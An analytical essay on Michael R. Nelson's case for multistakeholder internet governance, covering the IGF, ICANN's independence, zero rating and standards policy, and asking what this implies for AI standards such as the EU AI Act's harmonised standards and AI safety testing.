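# Michael R. Nelson on multistakeholder internet governance as a model for AI governance

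## The Internet Governance Forum and Nelson's part in internet policy

Michael R. Nelson is a technology policy specialist who has worked on the internet since the late 1980s. He worked first in the US Senate, the White House and the Federal Communications Commission, then at IBM, Microsoft and Cloudflare, and later joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. For much of that time he has defended multistakeholder internet governance, in which engineers, companies, campaigners and governments all take part and no treaty organisation is in charge. Governments are now arguing over who should oversee artificial intelligence across borders, and one precedent they cite is internet governance. Its usefulness as a precedent depends on what the internet's institutions do.

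### Who runs what

The internet is made up of more than 70,000 separate networks, according to *What Is Internet Governance?* from the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet and where Nelson held a post until 2007. The networks work as one because their operators follow the same technical rules, and several organisations divide the work of writing and maintaining those rules.

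The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that determine how machines package data and pass it along. Anyone can take part, mostly online, without having to attend its meetings. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web, the linked pages and applications that run on top of the internet. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit, coordinates the names and numbers that computers use to find one another, and regional registries hand out the numerical addresses. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), an intergovernmental organisation in the UN system, has traditionally dealt with telephone systems.

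Nelson gave a similar but longer list of what internet governance covers in a 2006 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, *Let the Internet Be the Internet*. It includes World Trade Organization rules on e-commerce, police cooperation against cybercrime, and the private agreements under which internet providers carry each other's traffic. The essay contrasts this with the old telephone system. In most countries the government ran or owned the monopoly phone company. Member governments worked through a single organisation, the ITU, to settle country codes, set the accounting rates that fixed the cost of international calls, and oversee equipment standards. On the internet, different bodies did these jobs, most of them outside government, and the market set the price of a connection.

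The two systems conflicted in places. When Nelson wrote, some ITU members wanted the union to develop new standards to replace the IETF's, and an ITU working group had spent more than seven years studying how to adapt telephone accounting rates to the internet.

### One decision, two procedures

In a multilateral process, governments decide among themselves, as in a treaty negotiation or a UN vote. Companies and campaigners can lobby but don't take part in the decisions. In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, technical experts and civil society (mostly nonprofits and advocacy groups) all take part. The long argument over who should supervise ICANN shows why the difference matters.

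The US government set up ICANN in 1998 to replace an informal arrangement run by technical researchers, and the Department of Commerce kept oversight of it. Other governments thought this gave one country too much control over the internet's domain-name system. In 2005 a UN panel, the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), concluded that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, and that any oversight body should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with companies and civil society fully involved. Some governments wanted to go further and hand the system to an intergovernmental organisation. States would then have settled ICANN's policies between them, and engineers who objected would have had to persuade their governments to act.

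Washington refused to give up its role overseeing ICANN in 2005. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance had damaged the country's standing as a neutral steward, the Commerce Department announced that it would give up the role in favour of a framework in which ICANN answered only to the internet's stakeholders worldwide. Domestic opponents argued that the United States had a duty to stay on as a shield against China, Russia and Iran. The handover took place in 2016. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* recounts the episode from a book by Milton Mueller, a public policy professor there who took part in many of these debates.

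Mueller's best evidence for the result is that ICANN refused a request to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine. If the request had gone to a body of states, it would very likely have been decided by a vote between blocs. But Mueller also finds ICANN's policymaking cumbersome, and faults it for a slow response to European privacy law and for the attempted sale of the .org registry, which raised doubts about its accountability. ICANN became independent because the one government with the power to oversee it decided to give up that power and chose who would receive it.

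UN texts blur the terms "multilateral" and "multistakeholder" more than the debaters do. The Tunis Agenda, agreed at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in 2005, calls for management of the internet that is "multilateral" and also fully involves everyone else. It reserves authority over internet-related public policy to states, as a sovereign right. It also calls for "enhanced cooperation", a separate track on which governments would address public policy questions on an equal footing, but not day-to-day technical operations. The claim that governments should have a separate track has survived every review, although member states acknowledged in a UN resolution of December 2015 that they still had "divergent views" on what it required, and asked for another working group.

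### How the forum works

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) came out of the deadlock over ICANN. At the WSIS meetings in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in November 2005, delegates could not agree on who should oversee names and numbers. They put the question off and asked the UN secretary-general to convene a forum where all sides could keep discussing the principles. The IGF first met in Athens in 2006.

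The Tunis Agenda gives the forum twelve tasks. Most involve discussion or sharing knowledge, such as discussing public policy, connecting bodies whose work overlaps, taking up issues that no existing body covers, and spreading expertise to developing countries. Another task is to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations", a phrase that has contributed to a long dispute over whether the forum should do more than debate. The agenda also sets limits. The IGF has no oversight function, does not replace existing institutions, cannot make binding decisions and has no role in the internet's technical operation.

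The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is open and has no membership. According to its *About IGF FAQs*, UN-accredited organisations can attend, as can other institutions and individuals with relevant expertise. Participants meet as equals and adopt no resolutions or treaties. The 2015 meeting in João Pessoa, Brazil, had 167 sessions on subjects including encryption, net neutrality and the abuse of women online, and the organisers webcast and archived all of them. Smaller groups work on single topics between the annual meetings, and more than 170 national, regional and youth forums have been set up on the same model.

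The IGF makes no decisions, so the main way to have influence within it is to shape its programme. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) is responsible for the programme. The UN secretary-general appoints its 50 to 55 members and replaces a third of them each year. After an open online call for suggestions, the MAG advises on the meeting's themes and structure. The Internet Governance Forum's *MAG 2016 Members* gives a fair idea of the group's make-up. It lists 55 people besides the chair and the host country's co-chair: 18 from governments, 14 from civil society, 12 from the private sector, 10 from the technical community and one from the media. Governments were the largest group but held only about a third of the seats.

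Funding has been the forum's weak point. The host government pays for each annual meeting, while the secretariat in Geneva has relied on donations from governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society. Some donors, including the Internet Society, also have strong views on the questions the forum debates.

The IGF has no powers, but Nelson says in a post for Cloudflare, *What is Internet Governance and Why Does it Matter?* (2015), that participants carry what they learn there back into corporate strategies, standards proposals and national policy, and that conversations in the hallway or on the beach start new projects. The Internet Society gives a more specific example, saying that sessions at the 2014 and 2015 meetings explained the planned ICANN handover and built trust in it. Both accounts come from supporters of the forum. They make it plausible that the IGF eased the handover,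 but they don't show that the handover would have failed without it.

### From five-year leases to a permanent mandate

The Tunis Agenda required the secretary-general to examine within five years whether the IGF should continue. In 2010 the UN renewed it for five years.

The next decision on renewing the forum's mandate came in December 2015. Nelson wrote that month that the length of the renewal mattered less than whether governments would start to define the agenda. They did not, and the United Nations resolution extended the existing mandate unchanged for ten years. It also asked for progress on working methods and on participation from developing countries.

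That mandate expired in 2025, when the General Assembly held its twenty-year review of WSIS. On 17 December it adopted the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which makes the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs continues to host the secretariat, which is to have "appropriate staffing and resources" under the UN's budget procedures. Member states invited the secretary-general to submit a proposal for sustainable funding. They asked the forum to report its outcomes to other UN bodies and to set up a dialogue among governments that also includes all other stakeholders.

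Permanent status made the IGF more secure but did not change its powers, and nothing in the text lets it make binding decisions. As the text is worded, the new dialogue among governments could either draw in ministries that have so far stayed away or become, in effect, a forum for governments alone.

The Assembly adopted the text by consensus. CircleID's *WSIS+20* describes restrained applause, many governments "equally unhappy", and US reservations on a long list of paragraphs. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, a summary of the closing debate, records continuing tension between the multistakeholder model and state sovereignty, and gives 2035 as the date of the next high-level review. Companies, engineers and campaigners contributed to the preparations, but the decision to make the multistakeholder forum permanent was, ironically, a multilateral one that only governments could take.

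More than 90 people attended a briefing for member states in New York in April 2026 on how to carry out the new mandate, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Briefing to Member States* (2026). The first annual meeting since the decision opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026. Its theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *APC at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2026* (2026). But the UN has not made the IGF its main venue for AI. The same outcome document refers to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both separate from the IGF, and leaves the IGF to discuss "emerging technologies" among other topics.

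### Nelson's posts, and who employed him

Nelson has a doctorate from MIT and came to internet policy through Congress. From 1988 to 1993 he worked for the Senate's Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space under Al Gore, and he was the lead Senate staffer for the High-Performance Computing Act, the 1991 law that funded supercomputing and fast research networks. In 1993 he followed Gore to the White House, where he worked on encryption, electronic commerce, and the Global Information Infrastructure, the Clinton administration's name for the worldwide network it hoped to see. He then directed technology policy at the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, and left for IBM in July 1998, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Nelson, Michael*.

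Nelson was director of internet technology and strategy at IBM from 1998 to 2007, according to a GFCC biography. His work included shaping standards for what IBM called the Next Generation Internet. He also organised IBM's participation in the Global Internet Project, which an IBM biography held by the ITU describes as a coalition of 14 telecom and computer companies working on key internet issues.

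While at IBM, he was also the Internet Society's vice president for public policy, until January 2007. In that role, according to ICANNWiki, he attended the Geneva summit and was "very involved" in the Tunis phase and in the first IGF. When he spoke in 2004 at CNI, a coalition of universities and libraries, he was listed under both his IBM and Internet Society titles. According to the talk's summary, the Internet Society was explaining to policymakers that "the genius of the Internet" lies in its decentralised structure. Nelson applies the same phrase to open standards and open processes in the 2006 essay. He wrote that essay while an officer of two organisations already engaged in the dispute it describes.

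Nelson taught at Georgetown University from 2009, and also worked as an analyst at Bloomberg Government and as principal technology policy strategist at Microsoft. His membership of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) first appears in the forum's 2014 list, which gives his affiliation as Microsoft. The IGF's *Multistakeholder Advisory Group 2015* lists him as an independent consultant, and by 2016 he was in a third term, listed under Cloudflare and Georgetown. He wrote on the Cloudflare blog that he represented the company on the MAG, which was true by then, but he had held the seat before joining Cloudflare. While at Cloudflare, he also submitted a joint proposal to the IGF with Courtney Radsch of the Committee to Protect Journalists, with Nelson listed for the private sector and Radsch for civil society.

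Three of these employers, IBM, Microsoft and Cloudflare, had a direct commercial stake in the rules. IBM and Microsoft sold products that depended on internet standards. Cloudflare speeds up and protects other people's websites, more than two million of them when Nelson was on the MAG, so rules on encryption or unlawful content quickly affect its business. All three stood to gain if companies could launch internet services without government permission. Nelson's government posts involved a different interest, because other states wanted to end the United States' role in ICANN. These interests do not make Nelson wrong about how the internet works, and few outsiders have seen it from as many positions, but he is praising a system he helped run, often on behalf of firms that did well under it.

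His current post is somewhat removed from that work. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's page *Michael R. Nelson* lists him in 2026 as a nonresident scholar in its Asia Program, working on the effects of emerging technologies, including machine learning.

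## What Nelson thinks internet governance got right and wrong

In a December 2015 post for Cloudflare, Nelson wrote that a single "mega-debate" underlay almost every panel at that year's IGF meeting in João Pessoa, whatever its official subject. He called the two sides foresters and gardeners.

Gardeners want order, so they decide which plants go where and pull up anything they feel doesn't belong. Foresters want a healthy and resilient ecosystem, so they don't choose or limit the species that grow in it, and they "abhor monocultures" in which a few species dominate. In policy, gardeners assume they should pick the best technologies, business models and rules. Foresters leave those choices to the market and the billions of people online, and they argue for permissionless innovation, the freedom to launch a new service or technology without prior approval.

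Nelson finds gardeners in companies and nonprofits as well as in government. *Korea's Path to Digital Leadership* (Feigenbaum, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) compares digital policy in four countries. In the opening chapter, Nelson complains of chief executives and politicians who want to limit the internet for "selfish, profit-driven reasons". He criticizes, for example, a South Korean rule that makes smaller networks pay the dominant phone companies a government-set fee for each megabyte they send to those companies' customers. Thierry Breton, a European commissioner and former telecom chief executive, was pushing for a similar rule in Europe.

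### Zero rating

Nelson says the two mindsets clashed over zero rating, among other subjects. Under zero rating, a phone company doesn't charge customers for the data they use on certain apps or sites. Digital Watch (2015) called it the "hot topic" of the week at João Pessoa. The best-known case was Facebook's Free Basics, which gave people in some developing countries free access to selected sites.

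It is unclear which side of this dispute a forester should take. The Internet Governance Forum's *A dialogue on "zero rating" and network neutrality* (2015), a rough live transcript of the main session, has good arguments for both. Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania appealed to the internet's own tradition, saying that when a practice shows enough promise but nobody is sure whether it does good, we should "let the experiment continue". Kevin Martin of Facebook said that Free Basics was open to any operator, and to any site that met its technical limits. He also said that half of the people who first came online through it were paying for the full internet within 30 days. On this view, a regulator who wants to ban it is the gardener.

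Under zero rating, phone companies and Facebook decided which sites were free, and critics called the result a "walled garden". Anja Kovacs of the Internet Democracy Project said that corporations stood between people and the internet far more than they had ten years earlier. The change had come in small steps, and she saw zero rating as another such step. Dušan Caf of Slovenia's Electronic Communications Council reported that operators there raised their data caps substantially as soon as the regulator ruled against zero-rated services in 2015. If so, the operators had been restricting use of the rest of the internet more than they needed to. But Yoo noted that enforcement in Chile and Slovenia had tended to fall on small newcomers, one with 1 per cent of the market.

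Nobody had much data. Helani Galpaya of LIRNEasia, a research institute in Sri Lanka, wanted Facebook to explain how it had calculated its 50 per cent figure. Dhanaraj Thakur reviewed the plans of the top mobile carriers in eight countries and found that only 13 per cent of those plans were zero-rated.

Nelson takes no side on zero rating in the post. The metaphor implies distrust of whoever does the choosing, and here both a company and a regulator wanted to choose. A forester might side with Facebook out of a belief in permissionless innovation, or against it out of a dislike of monocultures. Perhaps the most forester-like option was a scheme in Bangladesh, described by Jochai Ben-Avie of Mozilla, in which phone users watched a 30-second advert and got 20 megabytes to use on any site they liked.

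### The case for leaving room

Nelson never sets out the argument behind the metaphor step by step. Pieced together from two decades of his writing, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee the best uses of a network.
2. When a central authority picks a technology or business model, it shuts out uses that nobody has thought of yet.
3. So policy should leave people room to experiment.
4. An international forum should therefore help people learn from each other, and not draft rules for them.

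The abstract for Nelson's 2005 Oxford Internet Institute talk, *Internet Standards, Internet Policy, and Internet Governance*, describes the internet as "designed to be almost unmanageable", with very little need for top-down management. In his 2006 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Nelson objected to the comprehensive rules some governments wanted against spam, piracy or cybercrime. He argued that a rigid solution would end up "freezing in" the technology of the day, and that governments could use rules against spam or fraud to censor political material.

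The best figure in that essay is the fall in the price of international broadband links, which dropped by 90 to 95 per cent in most markets during the years the ITU's working group spent on pricing. Prices could evidently fall a long way without the ITU. The figure is weaker evidence about the remaining markets, where governments presumably had more reason to ask for help.

In 2024 Nelson summed up the policy as "First, do no harm", a maxim from the doctors' oath. He and his colleagues in the Clinton White House applied it to the internet. He says it has guided him throughout his career, and he describes his work since the White House as trying to "stop stupid stuff". He thinks policymakers in countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and the United States mostly made the right choices. He credits those choices with the internet's growth from under a million users at the start of the 1990s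 to over half of humanity by 2024. He says that in the United States they also enabled the first trillion-dollar companies.

The growth is real, but it is hard to know how much the maxim contributed. China also brought most of its population online, under very different rules. Nelson lists India among the countries that chose well, yet a few pages later he cites it, along with China, as an example of how to fragment the internet by blocking foreign apps. User numbers are therefore weak evidence for light regulation. The variety of new services is better evidence, since small firms could start them without asking permission. Nelson also counts the trillion-dollar companies as a success, which is hard to square with his dislike of monocultures.

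"First, do no harm" still allowed for government action. Gore spent more than three years helping to pass the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which removed barriers to a competitive market for internet services.

### The report card

Nelson thinks gardeners have a built-in political advantage because they can point to problems everybody can see, such as hate speech, the lack of privacy online and the digital divide, while foresters can't point to services that don't exist yet. In 2024 he applies this idea to encryption, arguing that if people don't trust that their data is safe, they will be slower to adopt new applications, and "we may never know what opportunities we would miss". This is a fair description of a political bias, but it is also a convenient one because nobody can check a claim about inventions that never happened.

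His most detailed account of failure is a report card for the United States. It covers three presidents over the ten years to January 2024 and grades how much the White House worked for consensus on eleven issues, using everything from legislation to procurement and speeches.

| Issue | Grade | Nelson's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the unconnected | A | Biden won bipartisan support for about $65 billion in 2021 and championed the programmes |
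| Broadband competition | B | Consumers had more choice of provider than ten years earlier |
| Encryption | C | One agency promoted strong encryption while the attorney general wanted backdoors |
| Cybersecurity of government systems | B | Three administrations kept a steady course, though each suffered major breaches |
| Cybersecurity of nongovernment systems | A | Companies spent more on defence and shared warnings |
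| Digital identity | C | Federal efforts kept starting and stopping |
| Content moderation | C | Politicians took vehement and self-contradictory positions |
| Data localization (keeping data inside a country) | A, falling fast | After decades of support for cross-border data flows, Washington abruptly changed its position at the World Trade Organization in 2023 |
| Data architecture (linking databases for wider use) | B | Agencies and industries worked separately |
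| Data protection | Incomplete | Congress passed no comprehensive law, so states and cities acted instead |
| Online copyright | C | Courts made policy piecemeal |

Nelson gives most of the poor grades for too little or contradictory government action. He wants a president who would use the office to explain the benefits of digital identity. On content moderation, he faults Biden for calling for the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what users post, without saying what should replace it. These grades reflect the forester approach less than his 2015 views did. The clearest exception is the A for nongovernment cybersecurity, where he says efforts came from the bottom up and needed less from the White House.

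The grades can't show that one country is doing better than another. Different people graded each country. Nelson calls the US grades the views of "just one analyst", and the editors say he is an easier grader than Byoung-il Oh, who wrote the chapter on Korea's report card. Korea's card also pools the judgements of contributors to three volumes. The lists of issues differ too. Oh added the regulation of AI, Elina Noor added digital inclusion for Malaysia, and Kenji Kushida left several issues out for Japan. So when Korea gets an F for the security of government systems and the United States gets a B, the gap may be due as much to differences between the graders as to how well the governments did.

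### Should the IGF make recommendations?

In the 2015 post, Nelson attributed the push for IGF recommendations to the gardeners, some of whom wanted the forum to draft specific policy because they saw problems that demanded government action. He preferred to keep it as a place for everyone to "debate and to learn from each other". Digital Watch's *Pushing the Boundaries at IGF 2015* (2015) gives the usual argument for that position, which is that recommendations require negotiation, and people who are negotiating a text stop exchanging ideas freely.

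The US ambassador made a similar case during the zero-rating debate. He was glad it was happening there and "not on the floor of the United Nations", because participants could take home what they had learned and use it as they saw fit.

According to CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024), critics of the IGF complain above all, and with good reason, that it is "strong on talks but weak on actions". This hurts small and developing countries most, since they can't afford to send people to meetings that don't address their pressing concerns. Nelson could reply that the forum's results appear later in the work of companies and ministries, but this makes them very hard to count.

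By 2015 the forum had found some middle ground that didn't need treaty-style negotiation. Participants at João Pessoa considered six best-practice documents and a set of policy options for connecting the next billion users, which drew on more than 80 contributions. They wanted to keep updating these texts rather than fix the wording. At another session, the Internet Governance Forum's *Dynamic Coalitions Feedback* (2015), the organisers reported on "idea rating sheets" collected online and on paper. In 2014, governments, companies and campaigners had negotiated a joint text at NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo, which weakens the claim that only states can negotiate one.

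Nelson's deeper worry was that governments would come to set the agenda, and this issue came up again in the 2025 negotiations. A late draft, the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Rev4* (2025), asked the forum to work on a "segment" for dialogue among governments, open to all stakeholders. The UN General Assembly's final text drops the word "segment" and refers only to a dialogue. The French domain registry Afnic, which took part in the process, says that participation and working methods were much debated. It still values the forum as a place for informal understanding where no single actor can claim pre-eminence.

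### Who is in the room, and who decides

Nelson's argument relies on users and open debate to do what a central authority would otherwise do. Both work less well when some participants have far more power than others. CircleID warns that when trillion-dollar companies and marginalised communities take part in the same discussions and nobody addresses the imbalance, the outcomes are at least superficial and "manipulative at worst". In the zero-rating session, a speaker from the floor told the panel that most of them were middle-class academics and intellectuals, and asked to hear from the poorer people who used the services. A woman from Bolivia, where Free Basics was already running, said that nobody there was debating it.

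Participants at NETmundial+10, held in São Paulo in April 2024, tried to deal with this. Their *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* consist of 13 guidelines and 12 process steps. Under the first guideline, organisers should be mindful of "power asymmetries" and give weaker participants information, resources and skills. Others call for a way to resolve conflicts and for tangible results. One step would let the wider community react to outcomes that go against its interests.

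Campaigners can use the guidelines to judge a process, including one that is multistakeholder only in name. But the guidelines are voluntary and don't specify who should pay for the resources. The full statement, NETmundial+10 (2024), concedes that the principles agreed at the first meeting in 2014 had still not been fully implemented. It proposes the IGF as caretaker of the guidelines, which the General Assembly took note of in 2025.

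Milton Mueller, who supported ICANN's independence, thought the São Paulo meeting was a flop and blamed the word "multistakeholder". In a June 2024 speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), he points out that nobody used the word when founding ICANN or the regional address registries. It came from UN summits in the 1990s, and the internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005, when governments were challenging ICANN. The word softened the message that states were losing power. Mueller objects that any organisation can invite a lot of people and call itself multistakeholder without saying who decides or what happens when interests conflict. He still defends self-governance by non-state actors, which he thinks the word conceals, and he finds the known alternatives to ICANN worse.

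This criticism applies more to Nelson's position in 2015 than to his position in 2006. In the earlier essay, he says openly that the private sector leads on most internet issues, and he argues that users decide when they choose providers, browsers and applications. This argument is weak because some users have very few choices. Kovacs said that the poor understand their interests as well as anyone, but "with far less options available to them".

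In the same essay, Nelson responds to the problem of unequal power better than his critics might expect. He asks for funding to help talented engineers from developing countries participate more in the bodies that write the internet's rules. He also wants those bodies to publish their standards free online, explain their work in plain language and hold large online consultations. Moving decisions to governments would not solve the problem by itself, because poor states can be outmatched in treaty negotiations too. But the companies most able to provide the funding are the ones whose influence is in question.

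### Harms that grow in the meantime

"First, do no harm" works well when waiting is harmless. Yoo's experiment is a good idea if somebody is watching the results and can stop it. Caf doubted that competition authorities could do this in time, since some cases against dominant telecom companies had taken eight years or more. Kovacs makes a similar point about centralisation, where each small step looks tolerable and users have fewer alternatives by the time the harm is obvious.

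In 2006 Nelson rejected the idea that nothing needed fixing, and listed spam, cybercrime, poor security and the cost of access as problems. By 2024 he was recommending that digital policy aim for competition, innovation, transparency and empathy. One option he sets out for privacy is a legal requirement that companies tell people exactly what data an app collects, why, and how they will protect it. A government can require this without choosing anyone's technology, much as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework gives organisations guidance without a single set of standards. He can also still make his 2006 warning that a remedy may do more harm than the problem, as when rules against spam become tools of censorship.

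That reply is most convincing where a government can still correct the problem later, as Slovenia's regulator did with zero rating. It is less convincing for personal data, because people can't easily get their data back once brokers have combined and sold it. Data protection is also the only issue on which Nelson graded the United States "incomplete".

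## Standards, standardization and the rules for AI

Nelson believes that a government can tackle a problem without choosing anyone's technology. This belief depends on a distinction between standards and standardization, which he draws in the opening chapter of the 2024 volume by Feigenbaum and colleagues. A standard is a technical specification, such as an IETF protocol, that lets devices, networks or applications work together. Standardization is the process by which governments and others influence which standards are written and widely adopted. Nelson takes the term from Carl Cargill, who has long studied how standards are made.

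Governments can take part in standardization without writing technical specifications. A ministry can buy only software with strong encryption, or a parliament can tell companies to fix a privacy problem and leave the engineering to them. Nelson's list of tools also includes speeches by political leaders, funding for research and testbeds, and norms about how people should design and use a technology. He counts business practices, such as having a plan for responding quickly to a cyberattack, as well as technology.

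### The case against a single standard

Nelson thinks politicians often say "standards" when they mean standardization. They usually want agreement, sometimes informal, about what responsible companies and users should do with a tool, and aren't trying to design anything.

The confusion does harm when officials take the term they use literally and impose one standard. This leaves engineers less room to find a better solution later. Officials also end up endorsing one approach over its rivals, which often favours the company or few companies behind it. Nelson concludes that governments should suggest goals and let people meet them in different ways, with different products built around different standards.

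Nelson's best historical example is the Clinton White House's endorsement of TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, when many other developed countries were mandating a networking standard from the ITU. He calls the ITU's standard much less flexible, and TCP/IP won.

But the whole internet now runs on TCP/IP, a single standard that a government endorsed. Nelson can still fairly object to compulsion, especially before anyone knows which design is best. He also accepts that too much variety can be a problem. One bad outcome he foresees for digital identity is competing systems that can't work together, which would confuse people and put them off. His argument therefore works better for goals that people can reach separately, such as keeping a company's files safe, than for goals that require everyone's equipment to connect.

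### How an organisation uses the NIST framework

Nelson's model for government action is the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He calls it "very successful" and says it has had a huge impact around the world. He was writing about an earlier version, since NIST (2024) published version 2.0 two days before the Carnegie volume came out.

The framework lists outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Suppose a small clinic is worried about ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The clinic first decides what to cover, perhaps its patient records and booking system. It gathers its policies, its existing tools and any legal requirements. Then it writes a "current profile", which describes the outcomes it already achieves. It may have an inventory of its software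 and train its staff, but have no reliable way to restore its records after an attack. It also writes a "target profile", which describes the outcomes it wants to achieve. Comparing the two gives the clinic a list of things to do, which it can rank by importance and cost.

The clinic still has to decide how to do them. It can keep backups in the cloud or in a locked cupboard, and buy from any supplier. NIST links to existing standards and examples, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the examples aren't a baseline of required actions. NIST doesn't certify anyone and leaves each organisation to judge whether the framework is working.

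The NIST framework is looser than the policy Nelson recommends. He wants governments to suggest the goals and users to choose the means, but organisations using the framework also choose their own goals from its list. The clinic could set a target it had already met. This flexibility also makes Nelson's claim of success hard to check, and he gives no figures on whether organisations that use the framework suffer fewer attacks. In the same chapter, he writes that most commercial and nonprofit organisations in many developed countries have worse security problems than governments do, and that breaches affecting millions of customers still happen often.

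### Rule-setters outside Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Nelson has edited three Carnegie volumes on digital policy with Evan Feigenbaum, a China specialist and former US diplomat. The first two are about data, and they describe Asian democracies that make their own policies instead of copying the United States, Europe or China. *The Korean Way With Data* (2021) covers South Korea's policies on online authentication, cyber defence and where companies may store data. *Data Governance, Asian Alternatives* (2022) adds India and rejects the idea that the world is splitting into a Chinese sphere and a Western one. The 2024 volume extends the argument to standards. Feigenbaum and Nelson think Washington, and to a lesser extent Brussels, has come to treat standards as a security matter and wants to stop Beijing from setting them. Many other countries don't share that view and are writing their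 own standards.

India and Korea differ from the big powers and from each other. The Indian government is promoting a common architecture to connect data across government and beyond. Korea has encouraged hundreds of companies to work with ministries on new uses for the data they collect. The editors think Korea's approach is easier to carry out. Dasom Lee, who wrote the 2024 chapter on Korean companies, finds that Korea often used national standards to protect its home market in the past. More recently, its companies have put more people into international standards bodies to be among the first to adopt a new standard and profit from it.

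These cases show that middle-sized countries make their own policy. They are weaker evidence that other countries follow it, and the editors write mostly of Korea's and India's potential to lead. The editors also concede that progress has been uneven, partly because agencies work against each other. Korea's foreign ministry has promoted the free flow of data across borders, while its security agencies have blocked exports of map data that North Korea might use. Nelson also doesn't consider every homegrown rule a good one, since Korea's network fees are among the policies he most dislikes.

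Kenji Kushida's chapter on Japan, in the same volume, is a useful warning. Japan developed advanced digital standards for mobile phones that were incompatible with Europe's, and ended up "leading without followers". It then helped create the global standards for third-generation networks and built its own networks faster than any other country. Japanese customers had features unavailable elsewhere, but the manufacturers and content companies were stuck in the home market. People called this the Galapagos effect, after the islands where species evolved in isolation.

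Japan did better at exporting its digital television standard. With government money and help for local industry, it persuaded Brazil to adopt the standard, and Argentina, Peru, Chile and the Philippines also took it up. Japanese companies still gained little, because television makers elsewhere in Asia needed only a cheap chip to make their sets compatible. Kushida concludes that setting standards doesn't necessarily give a country's companies an advantage, and that it matters which standards the country sets. Japan now prefers to adopt global standards, and on AI it is looking for the best parts of the American and European approaches.

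### AI standards at the end of 2026

In early 2024 Nelson complained that policymakers in Brussels and Washington were drafting laws to "fix AI" while neglecting more fundamental digital policy. The EU's AI Act is now the clearest case of a government setting goals for AI and asking standards bodies to work out how companies can meet them.

The act places duties on companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write "harmonised" standards for it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the act and, if satisfied, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard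 covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they must then show themselves that they meet the requirements.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management, meaning how a company governs, documents and controls the development of an AI system throughout its life. Other parts of the set are unfinished. The two bodies sent out a draft on risk management for comment in May 2026, according to their *AI Risk Management* (2026), and a cybersecurity standard is due in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

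European Union legislators acknowledged in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

This is awkward for Nelson because the act had set goals and let companies choose the means, yet many of them wanted to be told what would count as compliance. At a February 2026 panel in India, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that regulators had referred to standards that did not yet exist. She said her company now gave those standards the utmost priority because it needed them in order to comply. A forester would probably blame the legislators for fixing deadlines before anyone knew how to meet them. That is fair, but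 the problem also suggests that freedom to choose a method is worth less when no accepted method exists.

To catch up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided as an exceptional measure that a draft could skip the formal vote if the earlier round of comment went well, but any comments would then have to wait for the next version. The European Ombudsman has also dealt with a complaint from a group that had questioned the Commission about the bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on the drafting committee. Nelson's worry that a standard can favour particular companies applies to the drafting stage too, because the people drafting it can write in what their employers already do.

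The United States has come closer to what Nelson recommends. NIST has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It is also working on a guide to applying existing frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework, to AI, and on a set of security controls for AI systems. At the February panel, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, said that some US states require those developers to have a safety framework but don't specify what should be in it, leaving some of that to the standards process.

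A joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC writes international AI standards. OpenAI has obtained certification under one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Lee Wan Sie, a Singapore government official, pointed out that no law required this and that a certificate helps a firm stand out. Lee also hoped to take Singapore's work on testing methods through ISO within a year. Kshitij Bathla of the Bureau of Indian Standards said that India would mostly adapt global standards and add guidance for local risks. Both countries are active, as one would expect from the Carnegie volumes, but they are working through a shared institution, an approach that Kushida's account of Japan broadly supports.

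### One mandated test or a stated goal

Nelson has not applied his distinction to safety tests for AI models, but it might work as follows. Suppose a government wants to keep models from helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It could write one test into law, with a fixed set of questions and a maximum score for release. Or it could state the goal and require each developer to show, by any tests it can defend, that its model gives an amateur no substantial help.

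Both of Nelson's objections apply to the single test. It would go out of date, and developers could train a model to refuse the known questions without making it any safer on others. A company that had helped to write the questions would have an advantage. At the panel, Meserole made a similar distinction between standards for a company's process, which can last, and particular evaluations, which need updating as models advance.

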